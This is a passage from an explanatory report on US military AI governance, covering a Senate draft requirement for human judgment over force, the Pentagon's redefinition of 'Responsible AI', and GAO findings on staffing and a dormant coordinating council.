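Congress may write the older wording into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force with people. The relevant sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to decision support more clearly than the directive does.

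The Pentagon has also changed what it means by "Responsible AI", its name for efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that a Pentagon strategy issued in January 2026 clarified that Responsible AI means using models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The change concerns what a supplier may forbid, such as the uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over, and does not help an officer trace the reasoning behind a recommendation.

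In the same report, GAO found that the programme's office had filled only three of its 10 posts, as Oliverio reported. In February 2026 the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the office. The ratio overstates the problem somewhat, because the services and agencies do much of the work themselves. But they were supposed to coordinate through a council that, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with.

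The council is meeting again but still has no charter setting out who is responsible for what. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's roles and meeting schedule and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to do so.
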